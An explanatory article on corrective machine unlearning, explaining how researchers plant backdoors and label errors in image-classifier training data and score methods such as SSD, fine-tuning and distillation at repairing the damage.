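# Corrective unlearning benchmarks: measuring the removal of corrupted training data from a model

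## What corrective unlearning is and how it differs from deleting private data

Corrective unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model to remove the harm done by bad training data. The bad data may come from an attacker or from a mistake, and usually the developer has found only part of it. To benchmark unlearning methods, researchers deliberately corrupt a dataset, train a model on it, give each method some of the corrupted samples, and measure how much of the damage it repairs. Most of this work uses small image classifiers, which are neural networks that sort pictures into ten or a hundred categories.

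A company might train such a classifier on 50,000 labelled pictures and put it into service. Some weeks later, its staff check a random tenth of the training set by hand and find 50 pictures that somebody has tampered with, which suggests there are about 500 in the whole set. The company knows which 50 to remove but not where the other roughly 450 are. It could check the remaining 45,000 pictures, but that would be slow, and infeasible for a dataset scraped from the web. It could also train a new model on everything except the 50, but that takes about as much computation as the first training run, and the training data would still include the other 450.

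Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) stated the problem in this form and named it in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. In their scenario, a developer inspects a random subsample of the data because inspecting all of it is too expensive, and wants to repair the model without taking it out of service. Retraining is expensive for large models, but not for the ones in the experiments. In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, de Santana and Cordeiro (2026) used a single graphics card to retrain a small network on CIFAR-100, a standard set of tiny pictures in 100 classes, in about 15 minutes. Retraining on about 310,000 food photographs took seven hours. The economic case for corrective unlearning depends on much larger models, for which these experiments are a stand-in.

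The idea of correcting models through unlearning predates the term "corrective unlearning". When Cao and Yang coined "machine unlearning" in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), they listed security and usability as motives alongside privacy. An attacker may have polluted a malware detector's training data, or a friend who borrowed a laptop may have filled its owner's recommendations with a quiz show. One malware detector took over a day to retrain without a polluted sample, and their method cut this to under a second. But they assumed that someone had already identified the polluted data. Cao, Yu and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Efficient Repair of Polluted Machine Learning Systems via Causal Unlearning* (2018), because no administrator can read through millions of samples. Their system, KARMA, starts from errors that users report and searches for the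 training samples whose removal corrects those errors. On spam and malware detectors, it found a median of 99.2% of the polluted samples. The search has to compute a new model for each subset it tries, which is practical for a spam filter but much less so for a deep network.

### Backdoors and label errors

An attacker who can alter both the pictures and their labels can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is in the input. In the standard example, from *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carries a special sticker. Without the sticker the classifier works normally, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the problem. For a simple version in their benchmark, Goel and colleagues turn 0.3% of the pixels white in some training images, all in the bottom right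 corner, and relabel those images as class zero. A network trained on this data learns to classify any picture with the white patch as class zero.

In a label error, the image is intact but its label is wrong. Such errors can occur without an attacker. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the test sets of ten common datasets, though this is only indirect evidence about training data. The pattern the errors share matters a good deal for unlearning. De Santana and Cordeiro distinguish labels flipped to a random class, labels flipped between similar-looking categories, and flips that depend on the individual image, as when an annotator mislabels the blurry ones. They also include "open-set" noise, where the image belongs to none of the available classes, such as a mushroom labeled "truck".

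Goel and colleagues chose a systematic kind of mislabeling, interclass confusion. They pick two classes, such as cats and dogs, and swap the labels on half the training images of each. The model then mixes up cats and dogs in general, including animals it has never seen. An annotation guideline that explains the difference badly could cause the same confusion by accident. *Machine Unlearning*, the project page of the Precog research group at IIIT Hyderabad, dates this test to 2022, when the group designed it to expose unlearning methods that leave some of the data's influence in the model.

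### The formal statement

$A$ is the training algorithm and $M_o = A(S_{tr})$ is the original model. The table lists the remaining terms with Goel and colleagues' symbols and gives the numbers for the company above, assuming the tampering is a white-patch backdoor.

| Term | Symbol | What it covers | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | $S_{tr}$ | everything the original model trained on | 50,000 pictures |
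| Corrupted set | $S_m$ | all manipulated or wrong training samples, found or not | 500 |
| Identified subset | $S_f$ | the corrupted samples that the developer has found | 50 |
| Identified fraction | $\alpha$ | size of the identified subset divided by size of the corrupted set | 50 / 500 = 0.1 |
| Retain set | $S_{tr} \setminus S_f$ | training data left after the identified subset is taken out | 49,950, of which 450 are corrupted |
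| Affected domain | $\mathcal{D}_m$ | inputs on which the corruption makes the model go wrong | every picture with the white patch, new ones included |

A corrective unlearning algorithm $U_{corr}$ takes the original model, the training set and the identified subset, and returns a repaired model $M_u = U_{corr}(M_o, S_{tr}, S_f)$. It has two goals, which Goel and colleagues express as accuracies on inputs $x$ with true label $y$:

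$$Acc_{corr} = \Pr[M_u(x) = y \mid x \in \mathcal{D}_m], \qquad Acc_{retain} = \Pr[M_u(x) = y \mid x \notin \mathcal{D}_m].$$

Corrected accuracy measures whether the unlearning worked, and retain accuracy measures whether it harmed the model's performance elsewhere. The algorithm can use the whole training set, but it has no information about which samples outside the identified subset are corrupted or what kind of manipulation took place, so it can learn about the corruption only from that subset.

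Correction therefore depends heavily on how the developer found the subset. Goel and colleagues assume that it is a uniform random sample of the corrupted set, which holds if the developer inspected a random part of the data and recognised every bad sample in it. A filter that catches only the crudest manipulations would produce a skewed subset, and they don't settle how representative a subset must be for correction to be possible. They also leave out false positives, which are clean samples that the developer flagged by mistake. The affected domain can also be hard to identify, because some attackers hide which inputs they are targeting and others try to lower accuracy everywhere.

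Papers use different notation for the same problem. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, for example, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) write $\mathcal{D}_c$ for the corrupted set, $\mathcal{D}_f$ for the identified subset and $\mathcal{D}_r$ for the retain set, and call α the discovery rate.

### Wrong data and private data

Most early work on unlearning had privacy laws in view. A person asks a company to delete her data, the company has already trained a model on it, and it now owes her a model that behaves as if her data had never been there. The usual definition takes retraining as the standard. In the version that Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, reproduce, an algorithm $U$ achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible model weights,

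$$\Pr[A(S_{tr} \setminus S_f) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(M_o, S_f, S_{tr}) \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same inequality holds with the two models exchanged. The probabilities are there because training involves chance: two runs with different random seeds give different weights. When ε and δ are close to zero, nobody can tell from the weights whether the company retrained or took the short cut.

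Goel and colleagues argue that correction differs from deleting private data in its goal, its constraints and its gold standard. Private data is normally correct, so a model usually gets somewhat worse when it loses that data, and the company accepts the loss for the sake of privacy. Corrupted data harms the model, so removing its influence should improve the model on the affected domain. This changes which methods make sense. Some privacy methods push the model towards an even guess over all classes on the samples it should forget. For a stop sign with a sticker on it, that would replace a reliably wrong answer with a random one, but the developer wants the model to answer "stop sign".

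No one has a privacy claim on a tampered picture, so the developer can keep the 50 bad samples, study them and use them in the repair. Formal privacy guarantees tend to reduce accuracy, and they bring no benefit here. The usual privacy tests aren't useful here either. One of them, the membership inference attack, uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given sample was in its training data. A repaired model might pass this test for the 50 identified pictures and still assign every picture with a white patch to class zero.

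### Why retraining stops being the gold standard

The most consequential difference is whether retraining without the identified data is the gold standard. In the privacy case, the deletion requests determine what has to be removed, so the identified subset is complete. Retraining without it gives the right result, but slowly, and research aims to get that result faster. In the company's case, retraining on the retain set means training on 49,950 pictures, of which 450 are corrupted, so the corrupted share falls only from 1% to 0.9%. There is no reason to expect much improvement from that, and a method that imitates retraining perfectly would do no better. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), which is otherwise about privacy, accepts the same conclusion about retraining.

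How much the leftover samples matter depends on how much the corrupted samples have in common, which Schoepf and colleagues call regularity. Samples with a backdoor trigger are highly regular. The model can learn the association from a few pictures with the patch and then applies it to every other picture with the patch, so the leftover samples restore the whole backdoor. Goel and colleagues found that the backdoor survived retraining even after they had removed most of the poisoned images. Random label errors have low regularity. From a leftover picture of a cat labeled "chair", the model learns something false about that cat and very little about other cats. Retraining at α = 0.1 therefore leaves nine tenths of the errors in place, but their effect is largely limited to the mislabeled pictures.

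A better standard is the model $A(S_{tr} \setminus S_m)$, trained without any of the corrupted samples. A developer cannot train this model without knowing all of $S_m$, but a researcher who planted the corruption can, and Goel and colleagues use it as their upper reference. *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* (Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter standard for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network using information from neighbouring nodes. It compares against an oracle trained on fully corrected data, where the bad entries are fixed instead of removed. With as little as 5% of the corruption identified, the paper's method recovered most of the oracle's performance and did better than retraining without the identified subset.

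Goel and colleagues say that corrective unlearning adds a statistical problem to the computational one. A faster computer solves the privacy problem by making retraining fast, but it doesn't help find the 450 pictures that nobody has identified. The developer could use the identified samples to look for the rest, which should work with many examples of an obvious manipulation in simple data. But even a picture of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours contains 3,072 numbers, attackers try to make their changes hard to see, and the developer may have only a few dozen examples. Goel and colleagues cite results in learning theory which suggest that detection may be impossible under such conditions. These results concern the worst case, so they don't show that any particular backdoor is impossible to find.

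Even at α = 1, retraining is not always best. De Santana and Cordeiro gave their methods every bad sample and tested open-set noise in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. When pictures from outside the ten classes replaced 30% of the training images, the original model scored 95.11% and the retrained one 93.77%. At 60%, the original model again scored 95.11%, but the retrained one fell to 90.98%. They explain that a network learns something about what photographs look like even from wrongly labelled ones, and that retraining uses less data. In a mixed setting, with 30% open-set noise and 30% ordinary label errors, the retrained model scored 75.64% and the original 89.34%. This result is odd because, by the paper's description, both 60% settings leave about 20,000 clean pictures for retraining, so the amount of clean data cannot explain the 15-point gap between the two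 retrained models. Even without the mixed result, the experiments show that if a developer wants accuracy, matching a model trained without the bad data is sometimes a poor proxy for that goal.

### Unlearning or untraining

Triantafillou and colleagues think the field has been using the word "unlearning" for two problems. They define untraining as removing the influence of the samples in the identified subset, and its target is the model retrained on the retain set. They define unlearning as removing the whole behaviour that those samples exemplify, and its target is a model that never saw any instance of the behaviour. They give the example of deleting two circles and a star from a dataset of shapes. After untraining, the model still recognises the two circles because many other circles remain in the dataset, but it gets the star wrong because there were few other stars. After unlearning,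 it would recognise neither circles nor stars.

The difference comes down to memorisation, for which they use a standard score. For a training sample $x_i$ with label $y_i$ it is

$$\Pr_{f \sim A(S_{tr})}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim A(S_{tr} \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

that is, how much likelier the model is to give the sample its training label when the sample was in the training set. The cat with the label "chair" scores high, since no model would say "chair" without having been shown that very picture. A single picture with the white patch scores close to zero, because the other 499 teach the same lesson. When none of the samples in the identified subset is memorised, Triantafillou and colleagues note, the correct way to untrain them is to leave the model alone. For the company with its 50 pictures, then, perfect untraining would change next to nothing, and unlearning would require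 a substantial change to the model.

When the identified subset contains every instance of the behaviour (α = 1), the two targets are the same model. Corrective unlearning is then an untraining problem, and methods from the privacy literature have a fair chance of working. Triantafillou and colleagues classify the removal of known mislabelled samples as untraining. Below α = 1, they classify corrective unlearning as unlearning proper, because the method has to generalise from the samples it has to the ones it lacks. Their definition of unlearning nearly matches Goel and colleagues' definition of corrective unlearning, but it requires the repaired model to be statistically indistinguishable from the clean one, whereas Goel and colleagues require only that it give the right answers. Triantafillou and colleagues also concede that an incomplete subset does not determine which behaviour it represents.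 The behaviour is fairly clear from fifty pictures with the same white patch, but fifty assorted label errors could represent many different behaviours.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, want to assign the words the other way round. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for matching the result of retraining without a precisely specified set of samples, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. They hold that unlearning should not suppress any capability the retrained model has. Strangely, this means that in the company's case a correct unlearning method must preserve the backdoor, because the retrained model still has it, and a method that removed the backdoor using 50 examples would have failed. Yoon and colleagues would presumably answer that such a method is useful and needs another name. They discuss poisoning only in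 the case where the forget set holds all the poison, so this problem cannot arise there.

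## How successful removal is scored

Goel and colleagues score a repaired model by the answers it gives, so a method that removes a backdoor using 50 examples counts as a success, whatever the method is called. For an unlearning method $U$, corrected accuracy and retain accuracy both depend on $\alpha$, the fraction of the corrupted data that the developer has identified, so they are written $Acc_{corr}(U,\alpha)$ and $Acc_{retain}(U,\alpha)$. A good method keeps both high even when $\alpha$ is small. In experiments on small image classifiers, retain accuracy hardly varied with $\alpha$, so Goel and colleagues report its average and plot only corrected accuracy against $\alpha$.

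### From a curve to one number

To summarise the curve, they propose the smallest α at which corrected accuracy reaches a set share, say 0.9, of what retraining without the whole corrupted set achieves:

$$\alpha_{0.9}(U)=\min\{\alpha : Acc_{corr}(U,\alpha)\ \ge\ 0.9\cdot Acc_{corr}(U^*,1)\},\qquad U^*=A(S_{tr}\setminus S_m).$$

Take the company with 500 tampered pictures among its 50,000, and suppose that a model retrained without any of the 500 classifies 90% of new pictures with the white patch correctly. The bar is then 0.9 × 90% = 81%. Two invented methods might have these corrected accuracies:

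| α | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 11% | 12% | 14% | 30% | 83% | 90% |
| Method B | 74% | 76% | 78% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

Method A first reaches the threshold at α = 0.8, so its score is 0.8 (lower is better). To get there, the company would need to find 400 of the 500 tampered pictures, which would mean inspecting about 40,000 pictures chosen at random. Method B never reaches 81%, so it has no score. Yet with the 50 tampered pictures the company actually has, B repairs most of the damage and A repairs almost none. If the threshold were 0.85 instead of 0.9, B would score 0.4 and A would still score 0.8. The score can therefore mislead when it is reported without the curve. It also ignores retain accuracy, so a method could score well by stopping the model from confusing cats with dogs, even if it made the model worse at recognizing trucks.

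Another weakness is that the bar is a share of the final accuracy, not of the damage. If the corruption is mild, the model may clear the bar before anyone has repaired anything. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, a paper on repairing models whose training data is no longer available, avoid this with a recovery rate:

$$RR=\frac{\text{accuracy after repair}-\text{accuracy before repair}}{\text{accuracy of a clean-trained model}-\text{accuracy before repair}}.$$

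The recovery rate is the share of the accuracy lost to corrupted data that a repair restores, so doing nothing scores zero and matching the clean-trained model scores 100%. In one experiment, CLIP, a pretrained image model, was trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Its test accuracy was 76.2% before repair and 95.5% after, compared with 98.5% for the clean-trained model, so the recovery rate was 87%. When the gap between the damaged and clean models is small, a small change in accuracy shifts the rate a lot. With 10% of the labels wrong in CIFAR-100, the damaged model scored 88.2% and the clean one 90.2%, so a baseline that lost 1.1 points had a recovery rate of −55%. The same loss in the CIFAR-10 experiment would give −5%. An average of recovery rates over many tasks can therefore depend heavily on the tasks where there was little to repair.

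### Attack success rate

Research on backdoors mostly uses a different measure. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class $y_t$. *BITE* (2022), a paper on backdoors in text classifiers, counts only inputs whose true class is not the target:

$$ASR=\Pr[M_u(x)=y_t \mid x\in\mathcal{D}_m,\ y\neq y_t].$$

The restriction makes sense, because a picture of class zero belongs in class zero with or without a white patch.

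A low attack success rate means that the attack has stopped working, but the model may still give wrong answers. In a ten-class task, a model that answers at random whenever the patch appears has an attack success rate near 10%, down from 100%, and its corrected accuracy is also near 10%. If the attacker wanted stop signs read as speed limits, the attack now mostly fails, but the model still misreads about 90% of patched stop signs, so a driver who depends on it is hardly better off.

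*BackdoorBench* (2024), which pits 12 attacks against 16 defences on small image datasets, has a measure for each side of this. Its robust accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their original class, which is corrected accuracy apart from the treatment of pictures that really belong to the target class. It also defines two combined scores. Counting negative changes as zero, they are

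$$DER=\tfrac12(1+\text{drop in ASR}-\text{drop in clean accuracy}),$$

$$RIR=\tfrac12(1+\text{rise in robust accuracy}-\text{drop in clean accuracy}).$$

The next table applies these measures to four invented models in a ten-class task. Each model is tested on equal numbers of patched pictures from every class, and the repair does not change its accuracy on clean pictures. Corrected accuracy counts all the patched pictures, but ASR and robust accuracy, and therefore DER and RIR, exclude those whose true class is zero, the attacker's target.

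| Answer to patched pictures | Corrected accuracy | ASR | Robust accuracy | DER | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always class zero (no repair) | 10% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| random | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| always "frog" | 10% | 0% | 11% | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| right nine times in ten | 90% | 1% | 90% | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The model that calls everything with a patch a frog scores best of the four on attack success rate. Corrected accuracy also has a limitation. It doesn't distinguish between the first three models, which all score 10%, although the attacker controls only the first. A paper that reports both numbers is harder to misread.

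Counted this way, attack success rate and robust accuracy add up to at most 1, and the remainder is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to a third class. *BackdoorBench* treats this gap as a measure of failed recovery. The gap grew with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 (10 classes) through a traffic-sign dataset (43) and CIFAR-100 to Tiny ImageNet (200). The paper plausibly attributes this to the right class being harder to recover when there are more classes, but ordinary error also contributes. The same kind of network, trained on clean data, got 94% right on CIFAR-10, 71% on CIFAR-100 and 58% on Tiny ImageNet, so even a perfect repair would leave a gap of about 42 points on Tiny ImageNet. Goel and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing with clean retraining.

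Some papers set a pass mark. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024), on training safely with poisoned data, counts a defence as successful if the attack success rate is below 20%, and cites earlier work that did the same. A model that guessed at random in a ten-class task would pass, with a rate of about 10%. Mozafari and colleagues instead multiply clean accuracy by one minus the attack success rate. Guessing at random on patched images lowers this score by a tenth with ten classes and by a hundredth with a hundred.

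The multiplication does guard against a cruder failure, in which a method lowers the attack success rate but destroys clean accuracy. They tested a backdoor-removal method from *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024), which was designed for developers who still have the training data. On a CLIP model for which 10% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures carried a trigger, the attack success rate fell to 0.5%, but clean accuracy fell to 10.5%, the level of guessing. Judged by attack success rate alone, this would have looked like an excellent result. *Potion* itself separates forgetting the trigger from "healing", where the model also returns to the correct class. Researchers on language models similarly distinguish dropping a false fact from recovering the true one.

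### New inputs and the corrupted training samples

A researcher can measure corrected accuracy on new pictures from the affected domain or on the corrupted training samples themselves, using their true labels. The choice matters little for a backdoor, where Goel and colleagues found the same trends on both, with higher accuracies on the training samples. With label errors, the two measurements can give completely different results. In their smallest interclass-confusion test, they swapped the labels of 100 CIFAR-100 pictures, a tenth of the maples and a tenth of the oaks. This hardly affected the model's accuracy on new pictures of maples and oaks, so unlearning had nothing to improve there, but the models still gave wrong answers on the training pictures after unlearning. They conclude that researchers have to check the two separately, especially when the corrupted set is small.

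In the REM paper, Schoepf and colleagues compared the two measurements across all their runs with a small image network, excluding models that unlearning had destroyed. The relation was nearly linear for backdoors, but there was almost no relation for random label errors because accuracy on test images barely changed whatever the method did. They therefore score correction on the training samples and use accuracy on clean test data to measure any wider damage.

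That is a reasonable way to tell methods apart, but it changes what the score means. Corrected accuracy on new inputs measures whether the model has stopped making a general error, while on training samples with random label errors it measures whether the model has stopped repeating individual wrong answers that it memorised. Users of a photo classifier might not notice the second kind of repair, because they may never submit one of its training pictures. But as Goel and colleagues point out, a model that classifies the manipulated training pictures correctly can help the developer relabel them.

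The training-sample score also mixes pictures the method received with pictures it had to infer. At α = 0.5, a method that fixes every mislabelled picture it receives and no others would get about half of the corrupted set right without generalising at all. Separate scores for the identified and unidentified samples would show this.

### Choosing settings without the correct labels

Most unlearning methods have hyperparameters, settings that control how aggressively they change the model. For Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), a method that shrinks the weights most important to the identified samples, Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations at each value of α. They call choosing among them "surprisingly tricky". The setting with the best accuracy on held-out validation data may leave the backdoor in place, because the affected domain may be a tiny part of that data. In their CIFAR-10 backdoor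 test with half the poison identified, only a few of the SSD settings with the highest retain accuracy also removed the backdoor well. Choosing by corrected accuracy would be better, but the developer may not know the correct labels of the identified pictures.

Their compromise gives equal weight to validation accuracy and to the share of identified samples whose predicted class changes:

$$\text{selection score}=\tfrac12\,Acc_{val}(M_u)+\tfrac12\Pr_{x\in S_f}[M_u(x)\neq M_o(x)].$$

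The selection score needs no true labels for the identified subset, but with more than two classes it cannot distinguish a change to the right class from a change to another wrong one. Suppose two settings both give 92% validation accuracy on the company's model. The first sends each of the 50 identified pictures to its true class. The attacker's label, class zero, was already correct for five of them, so 45 predictions change and the selection score is ½(0.92 + 0.90) = 0.91. The second setting makes the model call every patched picture a frog. If none of the 50 is still predicted as class zero, all 50 predictions have changed and the score is ½(0.92 + 1.00) = 0.96. The rule therefore selects the second setting, even though its corrected accuracy is about 10%.

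The example is invented, but published criticism of the rule begins with the problem its five pictures show. In *Potion*, Schoepf and colleagues argue that about a tenth of the poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures already carry their true label, so a method can reach a 100% change only by damaging the model. They suspect that this caused SSD's sudden accuracy losses of up to 20 points. They also object that the developer's remaining data still contains poison. When unlearning succeeds, the model's predictions stop matching the false labels on those samples, which looks like damage. This second objection applies only if the validation data comes from the contaminated set, and the effect would be small for the company, because 450 bad pictures among 49,950 can lower measured accuracy by at most 0.9 points.

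Their own rule makes the method more aggressive step by step and stops when accuracy on the identified pictures, measured against the attacker's labels, drops to 20% of its starting value. The 20% allows for identified pictures whose labels were correct. In their tests on CIFAR-10, thresholds below about 10% damaged the model, and thresholds of 50% or more stopped the process before the backdoor was gone. Replacing the old selection rule with this one, while still using SSD, raised corrected accuracy from 83.41% to 87.52% of what clean retraining achieves and reduced the average loss of ordinary accuracy from 5.68 to 3.76 points. These are averages over tests with small networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and results varied widely between tests. Still, part of the apparent difference between unlearning methods may come from how people tuned them.

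The frog model would also pass the stopping rule, which checks only that pictures are no longer assigned to the attacker's class. The rule therefore works only if the method doesn't move them to another wrong class. For backdoors, Mozafari and colleagues use a similar check, choosing the smallest edit that lowers attack success on their samples to 1%. Random guessing would fail that check with ten classes, where attack success would be about 10%, but would roughly meet it with a hundred.

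The criterion for label errors uses no labels. It measures how often each picture and its nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation receive the same predicted class, with a penalty if the model predicts too few classes. This favours a model that sorts pictures into clean groups, even if it names the groups wrongly. A model that separated cats from dogs perfectly but swapped their labels would get the same score as one that labelled them correctly.

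### Utility × Healed and what the average hides

Schoepf and colleagues combine correction and ordinary performance into one score. "Healed" is accuracy on the corrupted training samples, measured against their true labels, whether or not the samples were identified as corrupted. "Utility" is accuracy on a clean test set. They multiply the two for each run, then average the products over three kinds of corruption and ten settings for the fraction of corrupted samples identified. Because the two are multiplied, a method cannot score well by forgetting everything and ruining the model, or by leaving the model alone with its backdoor intact.

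Some of their averages for ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted samples are:

| Method | Mean Healed | Mean Utility | Product of the means | Reported mean of the products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.16% | 90.54% | 73.5% | 73.40% |
| Retraining without the identified subset | 53.61% | 90.46% | 48.5% | 48.52% |
| Potion | 49.39% | 53.06% | 26.2% | 36.16% |
| No unlearning | 35.33% | 89.94% | 31.8% | 31.72% |

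The last two columns agree for three of the rows but differ by ten points for Potion. The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Utility hardly varies for the other three methods, so their covariance is near zero. Potion's Healed and Utility scores evidently rise and fall together across runs. For example, a method that scored 90% on both in half the tasks and 10% on both in the other half would average 50% on each, but its mean product would be 41%, not the 25% given by multiplying the means. If the averages cover 90 runs (the grid times three random seeds), the paper's standard errors imply a correlation of about 0.93 between Potion's two scores.

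Potion's mean Utility of 53% averages tasks where the model stayed usable with tasks where Potion badly damaged it, so it does not describe a model that is right half the time. A developer who knew that the problem was a backdoor could use Potion despite its low rank, but one with random label errors should avoid it. Schoepf and colleagues make a similar point about gradient ascent, which trains the model away from its answers on the identified samples. It averages 55.50%, ahead of retraining, but fails on whole regions of the grid.

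The product also treats the two accuracies as interchangeable, which few developers would do. When Schoepf and colleagues applied Potion to a network trained to limit memorisation, Potion's score rose to 51.30%, above retraining's 48.52%, even though its mean clean accuracy was 62.86%, against 90.46% for retraining.

Scores from different networks are also hard to compare, because models can score substantially above zero without any unlearning, and this starting score varies by network. Without unlearning, a vision transformer trained to read house numbers scored 51.02%, while the ResNet-9 scored 31.72%. REM reached 73% on both, so it improved the transformer's score by about half as much.

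### What a scorer has to know

Computing corrected accuracy requires knowing which inputs the corruption affects and what the right answers are. A researcher who planted a white patch can stamp it on any test picture and look up the true class. The company's staff may be able to do the same if the 50 pictures make the patch obvious, but not if the attacker hides the target. If an attack lowers accuracy everywhere, the affected domain is the whole input space, and no inputs are left for measuring retain accuracy. Goel and colleagues accept that such cases need their own objectives. Tests for leftover traces of known samples, such as membership inference and the Gaussian-noise test, do not require correct answers, but they cannot show whether the model's answers are right.

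Most of these scores are unavailable when the errors were not planted deliberately. Mozafari and colleagues tried their method on Clothing1M, a collection of clothing pictures with naturally occurring label errors. Without a list of the wrong labels, they had no corrupted set to score and no model trained on clean data to compare with. They could report only test accuracy, which rose from 66.42% to 69.26%. Simple fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures with their original validation labels reached 71.64%.

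Even when the corruption is planted deliberately, scoring depends on labels that people assigned earlier, and those can be wrong. Mozafari and colleagues examined the supposedly clean training pictures whose predicted class changed first during a repair, and found that many were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual. If a picture's "true" label is wrong, an accuracy score counts the model's correct answer as an error.

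## The first benchmark: image classifiers with only part of the corruption identified

Goel and colleagues avoid most of these scoring problems because they planted the corruption in their benchmark themselves. They posted a first version in February 2024 and published the final one that October. They say the paper introduces no new unlearning method or kind of corruption. They tested five existing methods on two known kinds of corruption and varied the share of bad samples that each method received. Later methods have improved on the results. For example, Schoepf and colleagues used *Potion* to raise the average backdoor repair to 93.72%, from 83.41% with SSD.

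### The datasets and the networks

The backdoor is the white patch from the earlier example. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, 0.3% is about three pixels. For interclass confusion, Goel and colleagues swapped labels between cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and between maples and oaks in CIFAR-100. They also ran the backdoor test on PCam, a collection of microscope scans of lymph-node tissue whose two classes are tissue with and without metastatic cancer.

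| Dataset | Network | Pictures with the backdoor | Pictures with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | ResNet-9 | 100 (0.2%), 500 (1%) or 1,000 (2%) | 500 (1%), 2,500 (5%) or 5,000 (10%) |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) | WideResNet-28x10 | 100 (0.2%), 500 (1%) or 1,000 (2%) | 100 (0.2%), 250 (0.5%) or 500 (1%) |
| PCam (two classes) | WideResNet-28x10 | 1% of the training set | not tested |

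The main results for backdoors use a 1% share, which is 500 pictures out of 50,000, the same numbers as in the company's case. The main results for swapped labels use the largest share in each row, because an attacker who can change only labels has less power and the effect needs more samples to show clearly. In both datasets, the largest share is half of the two affected classes, or 5,000 of the 10,000 cats and dogs in one and 500 of the 1,000 maples and oaks in the other.

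For each setting, they trained a network on the corrupted data and drew the identified subset at random, varying α from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. They then applied each method and measured corrected accuracy on new pictures, averaging over three random seeds. They ran everything on a single consumer graphics card. Training on CIFAR-10 took 4,000 steps of 512 pictures, or about 41 passes through the dataset.

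### The five methods

The retraining baseline discards the damaged network and trains a new one on the retain set with the original procedure.

Fine-tuning keeps the damaged network and trains it for another 1,000 steps on the retain set, without the identified samples. It relies on "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned from samples that are no longer in their training. In *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) introduced the interclass-confusion test and a version of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it trains only the last few layers. They found that changing only the final layer removes only a small part of what the network learned from the mislabelled pictures, because traces remain in the early layers. For the later benchmark, they therefore fine-tuned every layer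 to give the method its best chance.

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) involves no training at all. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, start from the idea that a network stores some of what it memorises in specialised weights, which matter a great deal for a few training samples and very little for the rest. SSD looks for those weights and shrinks them. It first estimates how important each weight $\theta_i$ is for a set of samples $D$, using the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix:

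$$I_i(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\left(\frac{\partial \ln p(y\mid x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2.$$

The derivative measures how much the probability of the label changes, on a log scale, when the weight moves slightly. Squaring it and averaging over the samples gives the importance. SSD computes this once for the whole training set and once for the identified subset, and divides:

$$r_i=\frac{I_i(S_f)}{I_i(S_{tr})}.$$

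A weight with a high ratio $r_i$ matters much more for the identified samples than for the data in general. If the ratio exceeds a threshold τ, SSD multiplies the weight by $\min(\lambda/r_i,\,1)$, where λ controls the strength of the shrinking. Otherwise, it leaves the weight unchanged. With τ and λ both set to 10, a weight with a ratio of 20 shrinks to half its size, and one with a ratio of 800 shrinks to an eightieth. SSD compares the identified samples with the full training set because most weights matter at least a little for any group of pictures. Foster and colleagues point out that deleting every weight with some importance for the identified samples would wreck the network.

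Another of the five methods uses distillation, which means training one network (the "student") to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the "teacher"). In Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues' *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, the student starts as a copy of the damaged network and has two teachers. On the retain set its teacher is the original network. On the identified subset its teacher is a "bad" one, a network with random weights that nobody has trained. The loss for a picture $x$ is

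$$L(x)=\begin{cases}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{random}(x)\,\|\,p_{student}(x)\big) & \text{if } x\in S_f,\\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{original}(x)\,\|\,p_{student}(x)\big) & \text{if } x\in S_{tr}\setminus S_f.\end{cases}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Chundawat and colleagues chose random outputs to protect privacy, because if a model were consistently wrong about the deleted pictures, an observer could work out which ones had been deleted. The company doesn't have this concern, and both halves of the loss are bad for its purposes. One trains the student to guess on the 50 identified pictures, and the other trains it to repeat the original network's answer, class zero, on the 450 unidentified ones.

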